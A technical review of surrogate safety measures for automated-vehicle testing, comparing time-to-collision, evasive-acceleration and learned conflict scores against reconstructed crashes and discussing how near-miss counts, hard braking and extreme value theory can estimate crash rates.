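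Some studies use energy instead. *Complete Street Design informed by Multi-Agent Simulation* (2026) identifies conflicts using a generalised TTC and adds a separate measure based on collision energy, partly to distinguish conflicts with pedestrians from those between vehicles. Total energy would wrongly rank the pedestrian conflicts as less severe, because at the same closing speed, a car hitting a 75-kilogram pedestrian dissipates about a tenth as much energy as a car hitting another car. An energy measure therefore has to account for who absorbs the energy and how well protected they are.

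Tejada and Legius, in *Towards a Quantitative “Safety” Metric for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine likelihood and severity in one formula:

risk = (probability of the hazard) × (1 − probability of avoiding it) × (probability of severe injury or death if it occurs)

If the hazard has a probability of 20% and the car has a 50% chance of avoiding it, the risk is 0.016 for the pedestrian at 30 km/h and 0.075 at 60 km/h. Tejada and Legius give a method for only one of the three probabilities, that of the hazard. They also treat the probability of the hazard and the chance of avoiding it as independent, while acknowledging that a vehicle better able to avoid hazards will face fewer of them.

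The injury probability is also uncertain. Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024), in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, examined German records that include a crash only if somebody was thought to be injured. For occupants on the struck side of a car, the unadjusted records put the 10% risk of serious injury at an impact speed of 140 km/h. When the researchers added an estimate of the missing injury-free crashes, that speed fell to 70 km/h. An analyst who used the unadjusted curve would therefore greatly underestimate the danger at 70 km/h.

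### Where the vehicle can go

Neither MEI nor EA, as Cheng and colleagues define them, accounts for whether there is room to swerve. A simulator has a map and every vehicle's position, so an analyst can exclude blocked directions before finding the smallest acceleration. If the motorway car has a barrier on one side and a lane full of lorries on the other, excluding those directions raises its EA from 0.90 m/s² to the 5 m/s² needed for braking alone.

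The grip available for braking also depends on what the car is already doing, because cornering uses some of it. Under the usual approximation, in which the tyres have the same grip in every direction,

braking available = √(grip² − cornering acceleration²)

A car taking a bend with a 45-metre radius at 15 metres per second is accelerating sideways at 5 m/s². If a wet road allows 5.5 m/s² in total, only 2.3 m/s² is left for braking. The car could easily meet a DRAC of 3 m/s² on a straight stretch of the same road, but not on the bend without running wide.

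*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) maps these limits by simulating many combinations of speed, TTC and friction, with a truck as the obstacle. At the shortest TTC that still lets a car stop, the time to brake is zero. At 50 km/h, that TTC is 0.7 seconds with a friction coefficient of 1 and 2.4 seconds with a coefficient of 0.3.

In 1,165 high-friction simulations at 30 to 72 km/h, emergency braking alone prevented no collisions above about 56 km/h. A controller that could also dodge or drift round the truck avoided about 35% of collisions at 72 km/h. By the same calculation, the shortest TTC at 56 km/h is 0.8 seconds, so these conflicts presumably began very late. Steering can therefore prevent some collisions when braking is no longer enough, provided the space beside the truck is free.

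An analyst can calculate these limits from a physical model or learn their effect from data. GSSM, a learned measure from Jiao and colleagues, accounts for context such as the road surface.

### Avoiding one road user and hitting another

The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. Another car follows 10 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver needs one second to react.

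If the ego vehicle starts braking 40 metres from the lorry, it must brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time. The follower then needs to brake at 6.7 m/s², which is possible on dry asphalt. If the ego vehicle waits until 25 metres away, it can still stop by braking at 8 m/s², but the follower would need 13.3 m/s². Even with full braking, the follower hits the ego vehicle at a closing speed of 8 m/s.

The ego vehicle avoids the lorry in both runs. Before it brakes, the ego vehicle's pairwise score with the follower is zero because the gap between them isn't closing. Taking the worst pair in each frame doesn't reveal the risk from the follower either, because the worst pair at that point is the ego vehicle and the lorry. The follower's score rises only once the ego vehicle is already braking hard.

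The ego vehicle needs a single acceleration that avoids all surrounding road users at once. If the others keep to their predicted motion, the smallest such acceleration is at least as large as the largest one needed to avoid any one of them, and it can be much larger. Sometimes no acceleration avoids them all, even though the ego vehicle could avoid each one individually.

Tejada and Legius extend their formula to several road users by adding up the risk from each hazard. Two moderate hazards then count for more than one, which is an improvement on scoring only the worst hazard. However, adding the risks treats the hazards as independent. In the example, braking hard lowers the risk of hitting the lorry but raises the risk of being hit from behind, so a program would have to recalculate both risks for each manoeuvre it evaluates.

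### Hidden pedestrians and late reactions

A pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van and into the path of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. The simulator has the pedestrian's exact position throughout, so it can score the danger while the car is still 30 metres away. But the van hides the pedestrian until the car is 12 metres away. The braking needed to stop in time is

required braking = v² / (2 × (gap − v × reaction time))

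| Starting point | Braking needed |
|---|---|
| 30 metres away, immediate reaction | 1.7 m/s² |
| 12 metres away, immediate reaction | 4.2 m/s² |
| 12 metres away, reaction after 0.5 seconds | 7.1 m/s² |
| 12 metres away, reaction after 1 second | 25 m/s² |

A system that reacts within half a second can barely stop in time on dry asphalt, and a driver who takes one second can't, although a developer would conclude from the score at 30 metres that the car had plenty of time. The simulator can record the frame in which the pedestrian first comes into the sensors' line of sight, and the analyst can count the reaction time from that frame.

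The score stays at zero whether the pedestrian stands still behind the van or nobody is there, so a car that sensibly slows down for the van scores no better than one that speeds past it.

*HERMES* includes reaction time when labelling conflicts for a prediction model. It combines TTC thresholds with distance limits derived from

stopping distance = v × (reaction time) + v × (braking time) / 2

where v is the initial closing speed. At 10 metres per second, with one second to react and 1.25 seconds of braking, the distance is 16.25 metres. The limits are there to remove false conflicts between road users who are far apart. They don't distinguish an attentive driver from one who is looking at a phone.

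Observable reactions can provide some of that information. *AgenticConflictLens* confirms a conflict only if TTC is consistent with evidence from the trajectories, the part of the road involved and the road users' response. It counts a drop in speed of more than 30% as braking. Someone who reacts has probably noticed the danger, but a driver who doesn't react may have missed it or correctly judged that there was none.

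Missed detections are harder to find when the encounter ends safely. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian who walks towards the road but stops at the kerb, the trajectories never come close to a collision. The run gets a good score, even though the same fault could kill a pedestrian who keeps walking.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* presents a method for identifying which road users a vehicle must detect. Because a pedestrian can turn at any moment, the method maps the roughly circular area they could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 metres per second. It compares this with the area the vehicle could reach, given its speed and the friction of the road. If the two areas overlap, the pedestrian is critical, whatever direction they are walking in. A developer can then look for critical pedestrians that the software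 missed, including those who came to no harm.

In simulated accident scenarios, TTC identified only 3% of the pedestrians labelled as critical, compared with 45% for the new method, though almost all the pedestrians TTC flagged were labelled critical. The labels came from other metrics and from a similar analysis of where people could go, so the comparison favours the new method and does not measure how often either predicts a crash. The new method is also deliberately cautious. A pedestrian could walk 8.4 metres in three seconds, so the method would treat nearly everyone on a busy pavement as critical. This is reasonable for deciding whom to detect but would exaggerate the danger of an ordinary drive.

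Recordings of real traffic can also miss risks, because a camera may lose sight of a pedestrian. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* notes that many roadside systems can record ordinary interactions, but far fewer produce trajectories precise and continuous enough to support claims about conflicts.

### Crashes and violations with nobody else involved

A car that leaves the road and hits a tree has no conflict partner, so a pairwise index cannot score the crash. These crashes are common. Lubbe and colleagues extracted Swedish records from 2017 to 2019 for belted front-seat occupants aged 13 or over, of whom 2,775 were in single-car crashes, 2,082 in turning or crossing crashes and 974 in head-on crashes. Single-car crashes accounted for 48% of the occupants in this sample, though their share of all crashes would be lower because the sample excludes rear-end collisions.

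One remedy is to treat the edge of the road as if it were another vehicle. If a car is 0.8 metres from the edge and drifting towards it at 0.5 metres per second, it will reach the edge in 1.6 seconds. A measure of the effort needed to avoid the crash works less well, because the crash happens when nobody makes an easy correction. The car needs a sideways acceleration of only 0.16 m/s² to stop the drift in time, and still only 0.5 m/s² half a second before it reaches the edge.

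On bends, the analyst can compare the sideways acceleration needed to follow the road with the grip available. A car taking a bend with a 100-metre radius at 25 metres per second needs 6.25 m/s², which is possible on dry asphalt but not on the wet road in the earlier example. This comparison shows how close a plan came to leaving the road, whereas NAVSIM's check gives only a pass or fail.

Breaking a traffic rule also gets good scores when the road is empty. Suppose the ego vehicle runs a red light at 10 metres per second. Cars on the other road have a green light, travel at the same speed and arrive at random, one every 20 seconds on average. With cars of the size used earlier, a collision is possible only if another car reaches the crossing point within 0.63 seconds of the ego vehicle. The chance of that is about 6%, so about 94% of these violations would have a TTC of infinity and an MEI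 of zero.

The simplest remedy is to record violations separately. In a simulator, the developer can also repeat the violation with the other traffic shifted by a few seconds and see how often it leads to a collision. This helps separate dangerous violations from minor ones, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down car when nothing is coming.

### How dangerous a drive feels

Researchers can also check a score by asking people how dangerous an encounter looks. In *Evaluating the Relationship between Surrogate Safety Measures and Traffic Event Severity* (2023), five trained observers rated 1,141 interactions at six uncontrolled intersections in two Indian cities as low, medium or high risk. Their ratings were reasonably consistent, but no single measure explained them. Both closeness and the likely consequences of a crash mattered. The researchers had told the observers beforehand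 that the chance of a collision depends on how close the vehicles come and on what the drivers do to avoid it, so the instructions may explain part of the result.

Whether somebody took evasive action was the second most important predictor of the ratings, after distance. The paper suggests that analysts could save time by studying only events with clear evasive action. That would discard 236 of the 1,141 interactions, and in a test of driving software it would hide cases where the software failed to detect another road user.

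In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 2,164 people short videos of scripted motorway events, seen from an automated vehicle, and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment in each clip. From 141,628 ratings, they estimated how perceived risk rose and fell during an encounter, then trained a neural network to predict it from the vehicles' motion.

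A score based only on the worst frame would miss how long people felt at risk, which could differ between two clips with the same peak. The network relied more on signs of conflict while perceived risk was rising, and more on signs of stability while it was falling. If people do the same, a formula with fixed weights can't match their judgement throughout an encounter. However, people may have used different inputs from the network.

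Even a score that matched these ratings perfectly could predict crashes poorly. Passengers may be alarmed when a car brakes hard with ten metres to spare, yet feel safe when it passes a cyclist whom neither they nor the software has noticed. A developer who tuned the software to such a score might make the car drive more smoothly but no more safely.

Danger ratings have some connection with crashes. The Indian study cites Åse Svensson's validation of the Swedish conflict technique, in which conflicts selected by their danger rating had the strongest association with accidents reported to the police. But that validation concerned human drivers, and software can fail in situations that a human would handle easily and that an observer would therefore rate as safe.

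## Checking scores against reconstructed crashes

Scores can be checked more directly than with danger ratings by calculating them for the seconds before real crashes and comparing them with scores for conflicts that ended without a crash. No score can separate the two perfectly. In the merging conflict described earlier, EA peaked at 1.21 m/s² before one driver gave way. In a side-on crash in Hunan, China, EA was 1.25 m/s² at 1.7 seconds before impact. Cheng and colleagues, who report both cases, point out that the risk was similar and that the outcomes differed because a driver reacted in time in only one of them. EA reached 31.97 m/s² in the crash, but only a tenth of a second before impact, which was too late to be useful. A score should therefore be judged by how well it separates crashes from other conflicts while there is still time to act.

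### AUROC, precision and warning time

Suppose three crashes had EA values of 6, 3 and 1 m/s² one second before impact, and four harmless conflicts peaked at 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. An alarm that goes off above 2 m/s² has:

- a recall, or detection rate, of 67%, because two of the three crashes set it off
- a false-alarm rate of 25%, because one of the four harmless conflicts did too
- a precision of 67%, because two of the three alarms came before a crash

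All three figures change with the threshold. AUROC, the AUC quoted earlier for ranking traffic clips, does not require choosing one. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The example has 12 ways to pair a crash with a harmless conflict, and the crash scores higher in 10 of them, so AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common crashes are in the sample. If the sample had 40 harmless conflicts with the same spread of scores, ten would set off the alarm. Recall, the false-alarm rate and AUROC would stay the same, but precision would drop from 67% to 17%.

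Warning time is how long before impact a score crosses its threshold. Lowering the threshold makes any score cross it earlier but also causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison requires thresholds that give every score the same false-alarm rate.

### 658 crashes and 44,180 conflicts

Cheng and colleagues compared 658 reconstructed crashes, from a database called CIMSS-TA, with 44,180 conflicts from five collections of real traffic in Germany, China and the United States. The paper gives these counts:

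| Dataset | Conflicts |
|---|---|
| exiD | 16,293 |
| SIND | 10,386 |
| inD | 8,844 |
| Argoverse 2 (lateral conflicts) | 4,481 |
| highD | 3,376 |
| Sum of the five | 43,380 |
| Total stated in the paper | 44,180 |

The five counts add up to 800 fewer than the stated total of 44,180. The total is probably right and one of the counts wrong, because the group's separate dataset of the riskiest 10% of conflicts contains 4,418 scenarios, exactly a tenth of the total. A discrepancy of less than 2% would hardly change the results.

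The study's first experiment is deliberately hard because it compares the highest score from each harmless conflict with the scores from every crash frame between 1.5 and 0.1 seconds before impact, including frames in which the danger was still building up. EA had an AUROC of 0.934, and the other measures ranged from 0.458 to 0.865. With each threshold set so that 1% of harmless conflicts crossed it, EA flagged 75.9% of the crash frames, DRAC2D 52.7% and TTC2D 48.2%. When the window began 2 seconds before impact, EA's AUROC fell to 0.875, and TTC2D came second with 0.795, ahead of MEI.

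Another experiment compared crashes and harmless conflicts at matching times, taking one frame from each case every tenth of a second. Over the last three seconds, the mean AUROC was 0.889 for EA, 0.829 for MEI and 0.684 for both TTC and DRAC. None did well three seconds before impact, when the AUROC was about 0.69 for EA and 0.62 to 0.64 for the newer measures, including MEI and TTC2D.

The next table gives each score's median warning times at two false-alarm rates and the share of information about the outcome that the score retains, a measure explained below.

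| Measure | Warning time, 10% false alarms | Warning time, 1% false alarms | Information retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA | 1.8 s | 1.2 s | 53.5% |
| MEI | 1.2 s | 0.7 s | 40.8% |
| TTC2D | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 40.1% |
| DRAC2D | 1.3 s | 0.7 s | 38.2% |
| ACT | 1.3 s | 0.5 s | 37.8% |
| TTC | 0.7 s | 0.4 s | 20.8% |
| DRAC | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 20.5% |

A warning counts only if the score stays above the threshold until the last frame before impact. If the score drops below the threshold and rises again, the warning time is measured from the later rise. This excludes early alarms that a driver would have seen disappear.

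The false-alarm rates here are percentages of conflicts, which makes false alarms seem rarer than they are. At 10%, a road user would get an alarm every 3.8 minutes on average in the urban recordings and every 11 minutes on the highways. At 0.5%, the strictest setting, the intervals increase to 76.7 and 219.7 minutes, but EA's median warning time falls to 1.1 seconds.

A warning 1.2 seconds before impact is of little use to a human driver. A driver who takes one second to react has 0.2 seconds left to brake, which on dry asphalt takes about 1.6 metres per second off the speed. Software that reacts in 0.2 seconds has a full second to brake and can slow the car by 8 metres per second. EA's lead over the other measures at low false-alarm rates is therefore more useful to an automated system than to a warning light on a dashboard.

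### How much a score reveals about the outcome

Retained information measures how much a score reduces the uncertainty about whether a conflict will end in a crash. This part of the study used the 658 crashes and the 40,417 harmless conflicts with a complete three-second recording. Crashes make up 1.6% of these cases. Knowing only that percentage leaves an average uncertainty of 0.1185 bits per case, which is the most information any score can provide.

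Cheng and colleagues fitted a statistical model that converts each score into a crash probability, and tested it on cases they had kept out of the fitting. Then

retained information = (uncertainty without the score) − (uncertainty that remains with it)

Averaged over the three seconds, EA retained 0.063 bits, or 53.5% of the maximum.

MEI averaged 40.8% and TTC2D 40.1%, so including the interaction depth added almost nothing overall. It helped a little two seconds before impact, when MEI retained 18.8% and TTC2D 16.3%, but at one second TTC2D was ahead, with 57.3% against 55.5%. One possible reason is that MEI gives glancing collisions low scores, even though they count as crashes. TTC2D warned 0.3 seconds earlier at the looser threshold, and MEI warned 0.1 seconds earlier at the stricter one. Together, these results are weak support for preferring MEI to TTC2D as a predictor of crashes.

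EA has an advantage in these data, but it is smaller than the headline figure suggests. Cheng and colleagues report that EA improves retention by 54.2% (over MEI) to 241.4%. They calculated the percentage improvement at each tenth of a second and averaged the results. This gives a lot of weight to the earliest frames, where both scores retain very little. Three seconds before impact, for example, EA retained 11.0% and MEI 5.5%, which counts as an improvement of about 100%. Comparing the overall averages instead (53.5 for EA and 40.8 for MEI) gives an improvement of 31%.

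The study also tested pairs of scores. Adding EA to a model that already had MEI provided another 12.4% of the maximum information, whereas adding MEI to EA provided only 0.7%. A developer who already calculates EA would therefore learn little more about the outcome from MEI. The corresponding figures for TTC2D, 23.7% and 0.7%, are harder to accept because they differ by 23 percentage points. By the paper's formulas, that difference should equal the difference between the two scores' retained information, which is 13.4 points.

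### Weaknesses in the comparison

The crashes are reconstructions, while the harmless conflicts are recordings of traffic in other places, with a different mix of roads and road users. A score might separate the two groups partly because of these differences. For instance, if the reconstructed paths are smoother than the recorded ones, extrapolating current motion will predict the crash paths more accurately, and every measure based on such predictions will look better than it is. Near-crashes reconstructed by the same method would be a better comparison group, but the study has none.

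The selection of harmless conflicts also puts time measures at a disadvantage. The sample included only encounters with at least one frame where TTC, ACT or TTC2D was 5 seconds or less, and at least one where the road users were within 50 metres of each other. This removed many of the encounters that time measures correctly rate as safe. Suppose it removed nine harmless encounters for every one it kept, and that both EA and TTC2D would have scored all of those removed below every crash. Over the full set, EA's AUROC would then rise from 0.875 to 0.988 and TTC2D's from 0.795 to 0.980, reducing EA's lead from 0.08 to 0.008. The selection is reasonable for a developer who already filters by TTC and wants to sort what is left, but it makes the results a poor guide to how the measures compare across all traffic.

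The AUROC averages and the information figures depend on how the events were aligned in time. Cheng and colleagues aligned the crashes by the moment of impact and the harmless conflicts by the moment when the road users were closest. By then, somebody in a harmless conflict has often reacted. EA falls once the reaction is strong enough, while TTC2D can keep shrinking, so some of EA's advantage may come from detecting that a driver is already dealing with the conflict. This is useful in a warning system, which shouldn't sound an alarm at a driver who is braking hard enough, but it is different from predicting which conflicts will end badly before anyone has reacted. The first experiment doesn't have this problem because it used the highest score from each harmless conflict.

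Finally, the group that tested EA also invented it, along with EI and MEI, and has declared a patent application for the method of calculating EA. An outside test would therefore be useful, but this isn't a reason to dismiss the results, which reflect poorly on the group's own MEI. The code for EA and the five traffic datasets are public, but the paper's data statement doesn't mention the crashes, so other researchers may be able to repeat only half of the comparison.

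There is less evidence for GEI. AutoChengh reports that GEI gave the earliest sustained warnings in conflicts between vehicles and powered two-wheelers, again based on crashes from CIMSS-TA, but the software's description includes no AUROC or warning times.

### A test of the Emergency Index by another group

In *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (2025), Jiao, Calvert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested EI as one of four baselines for their own measure, the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM). They had no part in creating EI.

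GSSM learns what spacing is normal. A neural network takes the context of an encounter, such as the road users' speeds, sizes and relative direction, and estimates how the distance between them usually varies in that context. The score depends on how unusual the present distance is:

GSSM = log₁₀(ln 0.5 / ln P)

where P is the probability of a larger distance in the same context. If only one encounter in a thousand is this close, P is 0.999 and the fraction is 693. This means that 693 encounters in the same context would have an even chance of including one at least as close. The score is the logarithm, 2.84. At the median distance, the score is zero. The approach draws on extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes.

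The network trains on ordinary driving, so it needs no crash data, but its results depend on which driving is included. Adding recorded lane changes from German highways steadily improved its results for lane changes. Adding crossings from American intersections improved its results for crossings at first, but those results got worse as the crossings' share of the training data increased.

The test used data from the SHRP2 study, which recorded everyday trips in more than 3,300 American vehicles between 2010 and 2013. Jiao and colleagues compared 2,591 dangerous events with 3,777 safe periods, when the same vehicles passed other road users safely. The same sensors recorded both groups, so differences in equipment couldn't explain differences in their scores.

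However, only 110 of the dangerous events were crashes, and the other 2,481 were near-crashes. The test therefore shows whether a score separates dangerous encounters from ordinary ones, which should be easier than separating crashes from conflicts that ended without one.

| Measure | AUPRC | Precision at 80% recall | Precision at 90% recall | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 0.900 | 88.7% | 81.4% | 2.60 s |
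| EI | 0.842 | 70.6% | 53.9% | 2.26 s |
| ACT | 0.824 | 85.0% | 79.5% | 2.78 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC (Guo's version) | 0.818 | 86.5% | 67.4% | 2.83 s |
| Time advantage | 0.700 | 73.8% | 64.0% | 1.73 s |

Guo's measure is also called TTC2D, but it uses the shorter of a lengthwise and a sideways TTC, so its results can't be compared with those for TTC2D in the EA study.

EI came second on AUPRC but last on precision at both recall levels. Its highest scores were reliable, but it gave low scores to a sizeable group of dangerous events. To catch 90% of the events, the threshold has to be so low that nearly half the alarms are false. Precision at that threshold is 53.9%, not much better than the 41% an alarm would get by going off every time.

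The results also varied with the type of event. For rear-end events, EI had the highest AUPRC, 0.911, compared with 0.858 for a version of GSSM that also used the weather, the road surface and the last 2.5 seconds of motion. Although EI was designed for movement in two dimensions, it couldn't reach 80% recall at any threshold for crossing and turning events, or for events with pedestrians, cyclists or animals.

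The data may partly explain EI's weakness in this test. The test vehicles had only forward radar, so Jiao and colleagues had to reconstruct the other road users' paths by assuming they kept a constant heading and speed. The reconstructed positions differed from the radar readings by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 metres on average. A difference of that size matters more for EI than for the time measures, because an interaction depth is often only a metre or two. The data also included only about a hundred crossing and turning events, and 31 events with pedestrians, cyclists or animals. The test didn't include MEI or EA, so it doesn't show whether they have the same weakness.

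GSSM's result also calls for some caution. The SHRP2 records don't identify the other road user in each conflict, so Jiao and colleagues used a vote among the safety measures to choose one. They kept an event only if one candidate got more than a third of the votes, with less than a third against. At least eight of the votes came from versions of GSSM, and four came from the older measures. Events that GSSM missed were therefore more likely to be excluded from the test. The rule excluded 172 of 282 otherwise suitable crashes.

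The warning times in this table aren't comparable with those in the EA study. Jiao and colleagues gave each measure the threshold that best balanced its precision and recall, so the false-alarm rates differ. For near-crashes, which have no impact, they also measured warning time up to the closest approach. EI's warning time of 2.26 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for EA, therefore doesn't mean that EI warns earlier.

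### Using the rest of the drive to establish the outcome

Reconstructed crashes are scarce, and reviewers may disagree about what counts as a near-crash. A developer with complete trajectories can avoid both problems with a method presented at a vehicle-safety conference by Yan, Feng and colleagues, in *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*. It relies on hindsight. A score has to guess what the other vehicles will do next, but after the drive the log contains the answer. For each frame, a program:

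1. starts the ego vehicle from its recorded position, speed and heading
2. moves all the other vehicles along the paths they actually took
3. searches for any combination of braking, accelerating and steering, within the grip of the tyres, that avoids them all
4. marks the collision as unavoidable from that frame if there is none

A good score crosses its threshold no later than the first unavoidable frame, and never crosses it in a drive without a crash.

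The motorway car closes at 20 metres per second on the car ahead and has 8 m/s² of grip. If the next lane is free, a swerve can still prevent the collision until TTC falls to about 0.67 seconds, so an alarm at a TTC of 1 second comes a third of a second before that point. If lorries fill the next lane, the car can only brake, and the collision becomes unavoidable at a TTC of 1.25 seconds, a quarter of a second before the alarm. The method accounts for the lorries because it checks the escape route against every vehicle in the log, which the pairwise scores cannot do.

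*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 5,050 simulated drives, 50 of which ended in a crash. Each drive covered 400 metres of a three-lane highway. The paper compared TTC with two measures that compute an evasive manoeuvre for the ego vehicle. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric assumes that the other vehicles keep their speed and heading, while MPrISM assumes that one of them makes the most dangerous manoeuvre it can.

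MPrISM missed fewer dangerous moments than the PEGASUS metric and TTC but raised more false alarms. In one harmless overtaking manoeuvre, it predicted a collision within 0.6 seconds because it assumed that the other car would swerve and represented each car as a circle wider than the car. The PEGASUS metric and TTC both missed an aggressive cut-in, TTC because the other car wasn't yet in the ego vehicle's lane. TTC had the lowest AUROC of the three. In another crash, both cars moved into the same lane, and none of the three measures raised an alarm before the collision became unavoidable.

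The method counts any alarm in a drive without a crash as false, even if the cars missed each other by centimetres. Yan and colleagues chose this rule because they saw no objective way to define a near miss, but the rule penalises a measure for detecting danger that a driver then avoided. The search considers only what the ego vehicle could have done, so a crash can count as unavoidable even if the other driver could easily have braked. In its basic form, the search lets the ego vehicle escape by leaving the road, although a developer can add the road edges as a constraint.

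The method is especially useful for simulated tests because the crashes and the safe drives come from the same simulator. A developer could also score all the drives with MEI and EA, and see which score most often crosses its threshold before the unavoidable frame. The result would also apply to the developer's own software, whereas the EA study and the SHRP2 test used crashes between human road users.

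### From a detection rate to the chance of a crash

EA flagged 75.9% of crash frames at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probability that an alarm comes before a crash also depends on the share of conflicts that end in a crash, which varies with the traffic and with what counts as a conflict. As an illustration, suppose that one conflict in 100,000 ends in a crash.

Of 10 million conflicts, 100 would then end in a crash. If we treat the share of frames as a share of crashes, the alarm would go off in about 76 of the crashes and about 100,000 of the harmless conflicts, so about one alarm in 1,300 would precede a crash.

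In the study's own sample, the same score and threshold gave a precision of about 94%, because the 658 crashes contributed up to 9,870 frames, while each of the 44,180 harmless conflicts contributed only one. When dangerous moments are rare, almost all of a measure's alarms can be false even if it has a high recall and a low false-alarm rate, so Yan and colleagues recommend looking at precision as well as AUROC.

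Better detection would hardly help, because even if the alarm went off before every crash, only one alarm in 1,000 would be followed by a crash. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% with the same detection rate would raise that to about one in 130. This is hard to achieve with motion alone, because *Simulating the Unseen* notes that even a time-to-collision (TTC) between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds is ambiguous.

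The detection figure counts frames, 15 in the window before each crash, so the number of missed crashes is uncertain. If EA had crossed its threshold 1.1 seconds before every impact and stayed above it, it would have flagged 11 of the 15 frames, or 73%, and missed no crashes. If it had been above the threshold for the whole window in three-quarters of the crashes and never in the rest, the figure would have been 75%, with a quarter of the crashes missed. The median warning time at this false-alarm rate was 1.2 seconds, which suggests that the first case is closer to the truth, since the second would have given a median of at least 1.5 seconds.

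A developer choosing conflicts to simulate can tolerate many more false alarms than a driver, for whom an alarm that is wrong 1,300 times for each crash would be useless. With these figures, a flagged conflict is about 76 times as likely to end in a crash as the average conflict. A team with time to rerun 1,000 conflicts from a large archive would do much better to take them from the flagged 1% than to pick them at random.

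## Estimating crash rates from near-miss scores

Estimating how many crashes a regulator or an insurer should expect per million miles takes more than a score that identifies dangerous conflicts. Researchers can either compare conflict counts with crash counts at many places and look for a stable ratio, or fit a curve to the worst scores and extend it to the point of contact.

### Conflict counts and crash records

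The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) used SSAM, its conflict-counting software, to test whether places with more conflicts also have more crashes. It simulated morning peak traffic at 83 signalised intersections in British Columbia using VISSIM, then compared the simulated conflicts with crash histories from insurance claims.

FHWA's 2009 summary, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, reports a significant but moderate correlation between conflict counts and crashes. Conflict counts accounted for 41% of the variation in crashes between intersections (R² = 0.41), and the rank correlation was 0.463. If you picked two of the intersections at random, the one with more conflicts would also have more crashes about two times in three.

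Models based only on traffic volume did better, with an R-squared of 0.68. Busy intersections have more conflicts and more crashes, so the two would correlate even if conflicts added no information beyond traffic volume. SSAM was at a slight disadvantage in this comparison, because the volume models used round-the-clock averages and the simulations covered only the morning. Still, the comparison leaves open whether conflicts help predict crashes once traffic volume is known. The simulations also produced too few conflicts between vehicles whose paths cross, such as when one turns left in front of oncoming traffic, and these were the only type that didn't correlate significantly with crashes.

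There were about 20,000 simulated conflicts for each crash, though the ratio varied by type of conflict. The ratio also depends on the simulator. At one intersection, the TEXAS simulator produced almost 26 times as many conflicts as VISSIM, so an analyst who applied the VISSIM ratio to the TEXAS conflicts would predict almost 26 times as many crashes.

Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*, Borsos, Farah and colleagues (2020) cite work from 1999 that found an R-squared of 0.70 to 0.77 at signalised intersections, but they describe the overall evidence as inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count as a near-miss. A review they cite lists desirable TTC thresholds of both 1.6 and 3 seconds for signalised intersections alone. According to *Simulating the Unseen*, the correlation between conflicts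 and crashes also varies with the setting, the threshold and the study design.

### Hard braking on 165,000 stretches of road

A much larger study uses hard braking by real drivers instead of simulated conflicts. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares hard-braking events in cars navigating with Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. A hard-braking event is any deceleration above a set limit. The data cover about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia, and 18 times as many segments had hard braking as had crashes.

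The model handles traffic volume directly:

expected crashes = (traffic volume) × (segment length) × (years) × exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The x values are the logarithm of the hard-braking rate and features of the road, such as its type, number of lanes and whether it has a ramp. Each β measures how strongly one of these factors is related to crashes when the others are held fixed. The model is a negative binomial regression, which is standard for crash counts because they vary more than a Poisson model allows.

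| | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for hard braking | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Standard error | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Extra crashes if hard braking doubles | 17% | 1.4% |
| Extra crashes if it rises tenfold | 70% | 5% |

The last two rows assume natural logarithms. Both coefficients are statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with this many segments, but the one for California is tiny. In California, a ramp multiplies a segment's expected crash rate by about 3.5, so knowing which segments have ramps would be far more informative about crash rates than the braking data.

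Li and colleagues illustrate their result with a merge between two Californian freeways that had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average freeway rate of hard braking. In their model, 70 times the braking would raise expected crashes by only 9%, so the ramps must account for much more of the danger. The braking data can still be useful, because a ramp can cause both the braking and the crashes, and the coefficient covers only what braking adds after the model controls for the ramp.

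In the same data, the conversion ratio varies widely by state and road type, even though the events are of the same kind and recorded the same way. The paper's rounded averages imply about 4,000 hard-braking events per crash on California's local roads, 600 on its controlled-access highways, and 1,400 on Virginia's controlled-access highways.

The braking data come from September 2025 and the crashes from earlier years, so the study can only detect dangers that persist, such as a badly placed ramp. It also compares roads rather than drivers. A fleet whose software brakes for shadows would have a high rate of hard braking for reasons unrelated to the road.

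### Extending the worst scores to contact

Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate crash rates from near-miss scores, without crash records. Engineers use it in the same way to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

Suppose a camera films a junction and an analyst notes the shortest PET in each hour. Each hour is a block, and this way of sampling is called block maxima. The theory deals with maxima, so the analyst puts a minus sign in front of each PET. A PET of 3 seconds becomes −3, more dangerous values are higher, and a crash is anything from 0 upwards. If each block contains many encounters, the theory predicts that the block maxima will follow the generalised extreme value distribution:

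G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

G(z) is the probability that the worst value in a block is at most z. The location μ sets where the values centre, the scale σ how widely they spread, and the shape ξ how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. The probability of a crash in one block is 1 − G(0).

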